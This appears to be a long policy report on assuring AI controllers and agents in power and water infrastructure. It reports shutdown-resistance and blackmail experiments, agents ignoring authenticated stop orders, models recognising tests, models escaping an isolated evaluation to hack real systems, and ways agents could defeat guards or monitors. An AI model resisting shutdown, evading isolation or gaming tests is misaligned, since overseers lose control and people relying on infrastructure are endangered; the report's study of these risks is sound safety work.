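- **The valve closes in 5 minutes every time.** The AI must have no way to hold it open, and it must also close during a power cut. A rusty valve that took 8 minutes would let the level reach 306 cm.
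- **The inflow never exceeds 2 cm a minute, and all of it comes through the valve.** If storm water leaks in through the roof and adds 1 cm a minute, the level reaches 305 cm by the time the valve has closed, and it keeps rising.

Engineers have to establish these facts by inspection and testing, with failure targets such as the SILs. That is much easier than testing the AI, because a valve and a float don't change when a developer releases a new model. But a guard that acts at 287 cm reduces the tank's usable capacity, because the top 13 cm, about 4% of its height, stays empty.

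A similar guard would help with the runaway voltage controller, which kept raising the voltage by 1% every ten seconds, starting 3% below the limit. Suppose the guard allows a "raise" command only if the highest reading is at least 1.5% below the limit, which leaves 1% for the step and 0.5% for meter error. It would allow two steps and block the third, with the voltage still 1% below the limit. Staff needed 100 seconds to stop the same fault. Power from customers' solar panels could still push the voltage up, so the guard would also need a conventional regulator to take over and lower the taps.

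The US Air Force has had a guard of this type on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot has almost no time left to avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level, climbs and then returns control. In 2016 it saved a trainee who had passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

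The unreliable controller here is a person, but the same logic would apply to an AI. The designers ranked avoiding a crash third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The count of lives saved is strong evidence that the guard works in service, though it doesn't give a failure rate. The system can avoid only what is on its map, so it can't prevent a collision with another aircraft.

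### How guards fail

The most direct way to defeat a guard is to feed it false data. If the tank's float sticks at 250 cm, the guard does not act, even as the tank overflows. An attacker can cause the same failure by falsifying the sensor readings. A guard that shares its sensors with the AI adds little protection, because one false reading affects both. Engineers can give the guard its own sensor, or three sensors and a majority vote. They can also have it raise an alarm when the measured level stays constant while the valve is open.

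False data can also make a guard cause harm. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic function that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. False sensor readings triggered the function on one flight in 2018 and another in 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. A device that can override an AI system needs to be checked for mistaken interventions as carefully as for missed ones.

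Some harm can't be written as a limit. The guard can compare the tank's level in centimetres with a number, but no meter measures whether a message misleads a crew. The switching agent might send a message that is accurate in every detail but makes the crew think a live line is dead. The operator could have the guard block all messages to crews, which would be safe but would remove one of the agent's uses.

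Actions that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. Suppose a hospital has two supply lines. One plan takes the first line out of service and relies on the second, while another does the reverse. Each plan passes a check against the normal network, but together they cut off the hospital. Forty plans a day form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, so checking every combination in advance becomes unwieldy.

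A simpler guard could check the actual state of the network immediately before each breaker operation. It would let the first line open but block the second from opening. That protects the hospital, but it may leave the second plan half finished with a crew already in the field.

Finally, an agent might alter the guard. A float switch wired directly to the valve has no software for the agent to reach. A guard that runs as a program on a server where the agent has an account is much more exposed, and agents have found ways past software barriers in real incidents. Ammann cites encouraging evidence that engineers can isolate such programs. In HACMS, an American military research programme, software components with mathematical proofs of correctness withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. One of these components was seL4, the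 core of an operating system.

Even with proven software, the agent could still get around the guard, for example by filing a routine-looking maintenance ticket that asks an engineer to raise the tank's threshold from 287 to 298 cm. The operator would need a rule against changing a guard's settings based on a request that the AI could have written.

### The controller and the agent

These methods help far more with the invented operator's voltage controller than with its agent.

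| | Voltage controller | Switching agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs a proof would have to cover | 40 readings, each within a stated range | Any email, ticket or manual the agent might read |
| Property to prove | Never "raise" when a reading is above the limit and none is below the lower limit | No complete definition of a safe plan exists |
| What a guard can check | The highest voltage after the next tap step | Particular rules, such as never energising a line where a crew is registered |
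| Where the guard gets its facts | Meters | The crew register, network diagrams and other plans, partly typed in by people |
| What happens after a block | The conventional regulator takes over | A planner finishes or rewrites the plan |
| What remains uncovered | Unmetered ends of lines, falsified readings | Misleading messages, and plans that follow every rule but still cause harm |

Size is one obstacle to a proof about the agent. The largest network in the competition was about a hundred times smaller than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in the steering experiments, and even that model is small by commercial standards. The lack of a specification is a bigger obstacle, because a faster verifier would not provide one.

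The competition included one set of problems about language. A language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters sorted the sentences into two classes. The verifiers had to prove that the small network gave the same answer throughout a box around a sentence and its known rewordings. The problem set's creators suggest that such verified networks could screen the inputs to larger systems. But the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and an attacker's rewording may fall outside the box.

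The operator can still put a useful guard around the agent. Rules about registered crews and hospital supplies are precise enough for a conventional program to enforce, and they would stop some of the worst plans whatever the agent intended. Staff would then look for the mistakes that no rule describes.

### Safeguarded AI

The most ambitious attempt to extend mathematical guarantees to advanced AI is a £59 million programme run by ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding document, argues that existing checks on advanced models can find problems but give little confidence when they find none. Test questions cover a tiny part of what users might ask, and expert attackers can't try everything.

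He proposed using advanced AI models to build a "gatekeeper". The models would first help human experts build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and state what counts as safe. For the voltage controller, the requirement might be that the chance of dangerous overvoltage anywhere on the network stays below 1 in 10,000 a year. Other AI models would train a controller designed to be easy to verify, and search for a proof that it meets the requirement. A small, separately verified program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it. People would still have to audit the model of the world, because if that model is wrong, even a valid proof doesn't guarantee that the controller is safe on the real network.

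The programme originally aimed to demonstrate this in a real setting such as balancing an electricity grid, but has since moved away from that goal. In November 2025 it cancelled the work on specialised AI models. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who succeeded him as director, reports that £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, went instead to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

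ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Existing first-phase projects continue, including one on medicine supply chains. A 2026 funding call invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and other physical systems as the tools mature, but she considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

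Dalrymple set out to disprove three claims that sceptics make about the approach, including that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. That claim is wrong in general, since the tank's specification is a single number. But it has been right so far for the switching agent, and better proof tools won't change that unless they also help people write specifications. Ammann acknowledges the difficulty. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully.

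Another claim is that training a provably safe system would cost too much to be competitive. The power-flow networks are some evidence against this, because they remain much faster than conventional solvers and lose little accuracy, but they are small networks on test grids.

The last claim is that nobody would use such systems even if they existed, because businesses would adopt mainstream AI instead. Dalrymple planned to answer this with the example of an organisation that relied on a verified system in daily operation. Without the second phase of physical applications, a power or water company will probably not provide that example before the programme ends.

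Infrastructure may benefit sooner from a more modest product, a formally verified firewall. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in November 2025 was such a firewall for the internet links that now connect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. At the invented operator, it could keep intruders away from the server that holds the switching plans, but it would not check the plans themselves, which reach that server through the agent's own account.

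## Whether general-purpose models obey a stop order

The hypothetical network operator can suspend its switching agent's accounts without the agent's cooperation. Whether the agent obeys still matters, because an agent that keeps pursuing its task may find a route that nobody thought to block. Researchers have started to measure how often general-purpose models comply with an order to stop. Most current models usually do, but the rate varies with the wording of the order, the work it interrupts and whether the model can check who sent it. Many models can also distinguish a test from real use, which makes good results harder to trust.

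### Why an agent might carry on

A protective relay that receives a trip signal opens its breaker because its circuit allows no other response. A language model receives a stop order as text, along with its task, the documents it has read and the results of its earlier steps, and generates a response based on all of this input. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on AI agents, describes even a firmly phrased instruction as "only another consideration the model weighs".

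Training can make a model more likely to keep working after a stop order, because developers reward agents for finishing tasks. If stop orders were rare in training, the model was trained far more on getting past obstacles than on stopping, and it may treat the order as another obstacle.

A stop order can also conflict with the agent's goal. If a manager tells the agent to clear the backlog of switching requests, it can't do so while shut down. Staying on is therefore useful to the agent even if its training gave it no wish to survive. Theorists call this instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate aims, such as continuing to run, help with almost any final goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent may have several goals, and respect for people's wishes could be one. Whether it resists shutdown would then depend on how it balances those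 goals, which instrumental convergence doesn't determine.

### The theory of indifference to shutdown

One remedy would be to build an agent that doesn't care whether anyone switches it off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley says the agent should shut down when someone presses a button, neither prevent nor cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. An agent that always did what people wanted would meet the first condition, but *The Shutdown Problem* points out that developers have found such agents difficult to create and would struggle to tell whether they had succeeded.

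An example shows why the three conditions conflict. Suppose the switching agent expects to complete 40 plans today if it keeps running and 25 if someone presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50%. If it leaves the button alone, it expects to complete 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 25 = 32.5 plans. If it reduces the chance of a press to 10%, it expects to complete 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 25 = 38.5, so an agent that counts only completed plans does better by interfering.

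The designer could credit the agent with 15 extra plans whenever someone presses the button. Both outcomes would then be worth 40, and the agent would gain nothing by interfering. But a credit of 16 would make a shutdown worth 41, and the agent would do best by getting itself switched off. The credit has to be exact, and the right amount changes whenever the agent's expected output does.

Thornley proved a more general result that doesn't depend on such numbers. In Thorstad's account, it makes six assumptions about the agent:

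- Its preference between two options stays the same whatever other options are available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes more.
- It doesn't mind if probability moves between outcomes that it likes equally.
- It predicts its own later choices and takes them into account when it chooses now.
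- It has no objection to interfering with the button as such, and cares only about the results.

If all six conditions hold, an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press to the outcome it expects after one, and will reliably try to cause the press if it has the opposite preference.

Thorstad mainly objects that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, yet drops it when he asks. An agent could similarly prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks it to. The request also gives the agent evidence that a person has seen a danger it missed.

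Thorstad discusses existential catastrophes, though, where an urgent warning would be hard to dismiss. Staff who halt a routine switching plan may not explain why, and the agent may have reason to think they are mistaken. His objection shows that resistance isn't inevitable, but an operator would still have to test for it.

Another approach is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who tried this in a simple grid game where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, while choosing the length of the game almost at random. Thorstad objects that such agents give up the coins that a longer game would have offered. That loss seems acceptable in a control room, because an operator wouldn't want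 its agent to decide how long it stays on. But handling maintenance tickets is very different from collecting coins in a game, so the method would need testing on realistic work.

### Disobedience or unclear instructions

In the best-known shutdown experiment, the AI safety group Palisade Research gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems in 2025. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would switch the machine off. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. According to Thorstad, three of the most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

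The models resisted shutdown much less often when told to allow it. When the instruction was in the user's message, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% after the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

*The Law of Stop* gives a higher rate of resistance for the same experiment, up to 97% for some models despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. The position of the instruction may explain the difference. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a write-up of a one-week replication, notes that Palisade found more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). This is awkward for operators, who would naturally put such a rule in the system prompt.

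Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the instructions were ambiguous because the models had orders both to solve the problems and to permit the shutdown, with no clear priority between them. When they stated the priority and explained how to comply, resistance disappeared in all three models they tested. A small replication by BlueDot supports this. OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of another 100 with the clarified instructions, although 100 runs without resistance can't rule out a true rate of up to 3%.

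The criticism is convincing about motive, because a strong survival drive would not disappear when the order is worded more clearly. It is less reassuring about control. An agent that ignores an ambiguous stop order so it can finish its work has still disobeyed, and someone who has just seen a dangerous plan won't word the order as carefully as a research team that has had weeks to revise it.

Clear instructions don't always stop a model from resisting shutdown. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room with a shutdown button. After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced this behaviour in simulation but didn't eliminate it. Ten physical trials are too few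 to give a useful rate, since 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Other experiments put models under much more pressure. An Anthropic study summarised in *The Law of Stop* placed leading models in a simulated company, where in 79% to 96% of runs they blackmailed the executive who was about to decommission them. Duke University's *I'm sorry HAL, I can't say that* (2026) describes tests in which seven models received orders that would have shut down another AI. In one test, Gemini 3 Pro preserved the other system instead of deleting it, which matters to any operator that plans to have one AI supervise another. *The Law of Stop* cautions that these experiments show such behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

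### 63,000 stop orders

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, tested more ordinary interruptions. It inserted a stop order at different points in records of agents at work and recorded what the model did next. It used 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. The six orders included a plain "stop now", a budget warning and a notice that someone had cancelled the task. Combining these with seven models and ten insertion points gave 63,000 tests.

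The models could also check whether the order was genuine by asking the test software to verify its digital signature. They failed to comply most often on Terminal-Bench 2, in 3.6% of tests, compared with 1.4% on SWE-chat and 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers had already run a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In a third experiment, they planted a false stop order in a file or query result that the agent had to read, and the right response was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

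| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check available | Obeyed a planted order, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without a way to check the sender, a model tends either to ignore genuine stop orders or to obey fake ones. Qwen never obeyed a fake order but ignored nearly half of the genuine ones, while Gemini obeyed almost every genuine order and most of the fake ones. An outsider could stop an agent like Gemini by emailing it a fake emergency halt, so the hypothetical operator has to authenticate stop orders sent to the agent as well as commands to suspend its accounts.

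Authenticating a stop order does not guarantee that a model will obey it. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had run a signature check confirming that the order was genuine. Some responses stated that the task took priority or was nearly finished. Kimi was ordered to stop because the budget was running out, and it treated this as a reason to hurry. On SWE-bench Verified, about half of the non-compliant responses included no reason.

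In the tests without a signature check, 77% of the non-compliant responses contained neither a refusal nor a request for a delay, and the agent kept working. Control-room software that checked only for refusals would miss most of these cases, so it has to monitor what the agent does after a stop order.

Four of the seven models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5, had no failures on SWE-chat in 3,000 tests each. But those tests came from only 50 sessions. If each session counts as a single trial, the failure rate could be as high as 6%, whereas 3,000 independent tests would support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000. The tests also covered only software work, and a reply agreeing to terminate doesn't prove that a running process would have ended. Biyani and colleagues add that an agent could get a perfect score by manipulating its operator into never issuing a stop order.

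### Stop orders in hostile tasks

Failure rates are far higher on ControlBench, the benchmark that Li, Feng and Sun built to test their definition of controllability. Its 900 tasks are split evenly among six categories, including evading policy, tampering with software supply chains and gathering information about internal systems. Each task gives the agent an objective, a safety or control condition, and something it must not complete. The researchers tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, running on GPT-5.2.

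The agent failed to yield in 63% of the tasks. Adding publicly available safety add-ons, called skills, reduced this to 58%, and an automated system for selecting skills reduced it to 59%. That is about 45 and 36 fewer failures in a set of 900 tasks. In the information-gathering category, the rate barely changed, falling from 93% to 90% with the add-ons and 91% with the automated system. Li, Feng and Sun conclude that agents often treated control signals as conversational preferences rather than as binding authority.

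A failure in these figures could mean continuing after a stop signal, attempting a prohibited action or giving usable advice towards a forbidden goal. The results don't separate these, so the 63% figure doesn't measure how often an agent ignores a plain "stop". The researchers also generated the tasks with techniques that people use to trick models into breaking rules, such as role play, harmless-looking disguises and splitting a forbidden job into steps. They then used a language model and human reviewers to select tasks with a real conflict.

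For the network operator, the benchmark is useful evidence about what could happen when a contractor's email contains hidden instructions, but less so about an ordinary working day. If add-on skills prevent so few failures under attack, the operator can't rely on them to make the agent yield, and needs a guard outside the model for any action that could hurt someone.

### Tests that the model recognises

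A model may obey a stop order in a test because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in 12 models, using records of 413 tests and 333 real uses. They asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark or a live service.

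Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. Anthropic also reports that its Sonnet 5 model mentions the possibility of a test significantly more often than earlier models did.

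*EvalDetectBench* measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it. But Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-relevant behaviour by altering the internal signals linked to test recognition. So at least some models behave differently when they identify a situation as a test.

Stop-order tests are easy to recognise. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each of their records came from a test. The estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench 2. For the real conversations in SWE-chat, the average was 0.43 before the two models saw the stop order and 0.79 after they saw the order and the response. On a separate set of labelled records, the researchers' chosen cutoff for these estimates correctly identified 90% of tests and wrongly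 flagged about 8% of real uses.

Recognition on that scale would make a test campaign much weaker evidence. Suppose the switching agent recognises 90% of tests and always obeys in those. Only 300 of 3,000 trials then give any information about how it behaves in service. If it obeys in all 3,000, the operator can claim fewer than one failure in 100, instead of the original claim of fewer than one in 1,000. An agent that ignored one real stop order in 100 would fail only one test in 1,000 on average, and would have a 5% chance of passing the whole campaign. Supporting the original claim would take 30,000 trials, and no number of trials would be enough if the agent recognised every test.

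This is a worst case, because a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would have otherwise. But the operator can't tell from the results whether the model did so.

The operator can make its tests harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues' method would let it replay its own agent's past work in an isolated copy of the system and insert stop orders there, instead of inventing scenarios. The rise from 0.43 to 0.79 suggests that the order itself reveals the test, perhaps because people seldom stop an agent in the middle of a job. The operator could change that by stopping the agent briefly every few days during real, low-risk work. Stop orders would then be routine, and an agent that recognised one as a drill would have less reason to treat the next one differently.

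A model can also make the opposite error and mistake a real situation for a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues warn that models may behave badly in an apparent simulation because they expect no consequences. An agent that mistook a live switching server for a training copy could therefore be dangerous, even if it would have been careful had it known the server was live.

### A test that reached real systems

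In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal evaluations of its models' hacking skills, with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. An internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

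The breach concerns whether models keep within limits set in advance, not whether they obey a stop order. For the switching agent, those limits mean staying away from breakers and relay settings. According to OpenAI, the models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026). In the shutdown experiments, too, finishing the task outweighed a restriction. In the breach, the restriction was a technical barrier as well as an instruction, and both failed.

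An operator can't use this incident to estimate a failure rate for its own agent, because the models had strong hacking abilities, their task was to use them, and OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the safeguards. According to a contents entry in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. That is the company's own judgement, and a breach still has to be stopped after it is detected. Still, a network operator that relies on isolation has the same kind of barrier, and a newer model behind the same agent may be better at finding gaps in that barrier.

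People also had time to act. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour emerged in OpenAI's research systems in May, more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The models were fast, but people caused a large part of the delay in responding. A utility could have the same problem if its agent tried a forbidden action and nobody was responsible for following it up.

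OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of the two months before that.

OpenAI plans tighter network protections, more confined working environments for its agents and a central process for responding to incidents. It also plans to monitor the models' reasoning, hoping to detect problems before the models act.

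### What reasoning records and interpretability can add

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. If the switching agent writes that it will finish the plan despite an order to stop, this warns staff and gives engineers a failure to investigate. Anthropic judged that the written reasoning of its Opus 4.8 model reflected the model's later actions well.

A clean record is much weaker evidence. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of that assessment, objects that monitors can't see reasoning that never appears in the text. It also notes that most of the evaluators came from the same model family, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions. The many silent failures in Biyani and colleagues' tests are a reason to take the first objection seriously.

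Interpretability research examines a model's internal activity directly, and it has already found things that the model's text left out. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its Mythos Preview model, reports internal signs that the model suspected it was being tested in about 29% of the records from the main behavioural tests. For the later Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. If that reading is right, explaining the rules more clearly to such a model won't be enough, because it already represented the rules it broke.

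The most useful application to stop orders may be a repeat test, in which a developer could run the same trials twice, once normally and once while suppressing the internal signals linked to test recognition. If the model complied less often in the second run, the first run would have overstated how obedient it is in service. If it complied just as often, the operator would have better reason to count all 3,000 trials instead of 300.

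The operator would still have to trust that the researchers had found the right signals and suppressed all of them, which nobody can yet guarantee. It also can't run this test itself on a commercial model, because it has no access to the model's internal activity, so it would depend on the developer to repeat the test for each new version.

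## Who would check, and how long a certificate would hold

The network operator can test its own staff and equipment, but it depends on the developer for any evidence from inside the model behind its switching agent. A certificate of controllability would therefore have to combine evidence from several companies, and someone would have to judge whether that evidence was good enough. If the model changes several times a year, that judgement might not stay valid for long.

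### The safety case

The operator would probably apply with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988 killed 167 people. Each oil company has to work out what could go wrong on its platform and argue that it has dealt with those risks. This approach suits new technology because it doesn't depend on an existing checklist.

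A safety case starts with a precise, falsifiable claim. For example, the operator could claim that the voltage controller causes harmful voltage less than once in 100 years when it runs within the operating envelope. The operator then divides the claim into parts, gives evidence for each, and lists the conditions that would void the claim.

| Part of the argument | Evidence for the voltage controller | What would void it | Could the switching agent match it? |
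|---|---|---|---|
| The AI rarely does anything dangerous | 3,000 clean hours on the live network; a proof about "raise" commands | Retraining, or conditions outside the envelope | No. Nobody can define the population of emails to sample or fully specify a safe plan |
| A guard catches most of what remains | 3,000 clean trials of a guard with its own sensor | A new threshold, or an overdue sensor check | Partly, for rules about registered crews and hospital supplies |
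| Staff can stop it in time | Timed surprise drills | A smaller night shift | Mostly, but staff can't recall a message that a crew has already acted on |
| The network runs without it | A day of operation without the controller | Loss of trained staff | Yes, while there are enough planners |
| All of this holds under attack | Tests with falsified readings | A new kind of attack | No. An attacker can write anything in an email |

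The operator could still get a certificate for the agent by claiming less about what it does. If the agent only drafts text and planners write the plans that enter the queue, the case for the certificate depends on the planners, whom the operator can test.

All five parts also have to hold at once. If each has a 5% chance of depending on a misleading test result, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 25%. To keep the overall risk to 5%, the operator must limit each part's risk to 1%, and the guard then needs about 4,600 clean trials instead of 3,000.

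A safety case can be long without anyone having tried to refute it. After a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case had missed the hazard. The people responsible for the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An assessor therefore has to look for evidence against the claim, including evidence that the applicant didn't submit.

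### Evidence in three companies' hands

The developer holds the agent's model weights, training records and its own test results. The vendor has the standing instructions, the code that connects the model to the operator's servers, and fault reports from other customers. The operator has the network data, drill results and staffing records.

The developer, the vendor and the operator each have reasons to withhold information. A developer can cite trade secrets, or the risk that attackers would use a list of the model's weaknesses. A vendor may not want one customer to read about another's near miss. The operator can reasonably refuse to circulate maps of its network, but it might also want to hide how many planted mistakes the night shift missed.

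For the voltage controller, an assessor needs the weights, because a verifier can't prove anything without them. The file is small, and the vendor could hand it over under a confidentiality agreement. An assessor would learn much less about the agent from its weights alone. The assessor would learn more by choosing the trials, having the developer run them on the exact version the operator will use, and seeing every result. A system with a 5% chance of passing one test campaign by luck has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten, so a developer who chose which campaign to submit could make a bad system look good.

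The state Senate's text of Illinois's new law on large AI developers, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may require auditors to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor without notes would find it hard to defend a critical finding a year later.

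Assessors also need a rule for missing evidence. When Carlucci and colleagues examined AI companies' published safety arrangements, they planned to mark each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown, and to turn every unknown into a specific request for disclosure. A regulator could treat an unknown as a failure wherever the harm would be irreversible.

Operators can produce some evidence without anyone's permission. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* proposes a method for defence and intelligence agencies that a utility could borrow. The agency tests an AI on questions that resemble its real work, identifies which permissions would let the AI cause harm by acting on each wrong answer, and restricts those permissions. If the switching agent confused two substations in a test on old requests, the operator could have it choose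 from a list of the right substation's switches instead of entering switch numbers. This reduces the harm only from mistakes the test reveals.

### Auditors whom the applicant pays

The applicant is the cheapest assessor and knows the most about the system, but it also has the strongest interest in passing. The EU's AI Act relies on self-assessment for AI used in infrastructure. Three US state laws signed in 2026 are meant to build up a profession of outside auditors.

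Illinois is the first state to make such audits compulsory. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above a set computing threshold must hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, and the developer publishes a redacted copy. The penalty for skipping the audit is up to $1 million the first time, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and up to $3 million after that.

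The network operator would learn little about its agent from this audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has the required plan for catastrophic risks and follows it. The Act limits these to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer could pass even if its model ignored one stop order in ten during routine switching work.

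California's SB 813 covers a wider range of products. Jerry McNerney wrote it, as well as the stalled infrastructure bill SB 833. A state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law has no size threshold, so these organisations could assess a small voltage controller as well as a frontier model. But nobody is required to undergo an audit before deploying AI, as the law explicitly provides, and the Office of Sen. McNerney describes the framework as voluntary.

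A companion law creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not seek a job with a client during an audit or take on work where a financial interest would impair their independence.

SB 813 and the Illinois Senate text both let a company pay for its own assessment, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. But if the company also chooses its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because the company can choose a different one next year. A regulator could remove this incentive by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fund that applicants contribute to.

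The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, its representative told legislators that no objective standards existed for judging auditors, and that a register without them would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". This criticism is fair for agents but weaker for learned controllers, because assessors already examine conventional safety equipment under IEC 61508 and could extend that work. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", but under the three laws the first compulsory audits and California's criteria aren't due until 2028.

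### Regulators and national AI institutes

Sector regulators have legal powers over operators and know how plants work, but the American record on assessing AI is poor. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the federal audit office, examined 17 official assessments of AI risk in critical infrastructure. None fully covered the six basic activities GAO looked for. They listed uses of AI, but none measured risk by combining an event's severity with its likelihood, so no agency could fully match safeguards to risks. The agencies had only 90 days, and the instructions they received were incomplete.

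GAO asked the Department of Homeland Security to correct the instructions quickly. The recommendation was still open in July 2026 because the department had paused new sector assessments during a wider policy review ordered in March 2025. The department now expects to finish by 31 March 2027, more than two years after GAO asked.

CISA, which coordinates this work, has lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, according to The Record's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA cuts*. Its acting director planned to hire 300. Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face 'standstill' amid cuts* (2026) reports that departures were especially damaging in the division that works with private companies, which run much of the infrastructure. In an August letter (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026), members of Congress asked GAO to examine how the cuts affect infrastructure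 protection. The cuts don't show that a well-funded regulator couldn't do the job, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does a similar one for reactors.

National AI institutes have the opposite strengths. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart had an operating budget of $15 million when IFP, a think tank, argued for a larger one. The US institute has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and works through voluntary agreements and standards. Its frontier assessment team was not hiring at the end of September, according to NIST (2026).

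Access depends largely on the companies' cooperation. In May 2024 British MPs expressed "major concern" that the UK institute could not examine developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. The US institute later agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. After the Hugging Face breach, ministers were asked in a letter published by UK Parliament whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Factors other than money also constrain hiring. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion rules, and security clearances that can keep out experts who haven't lived in Britain for long.

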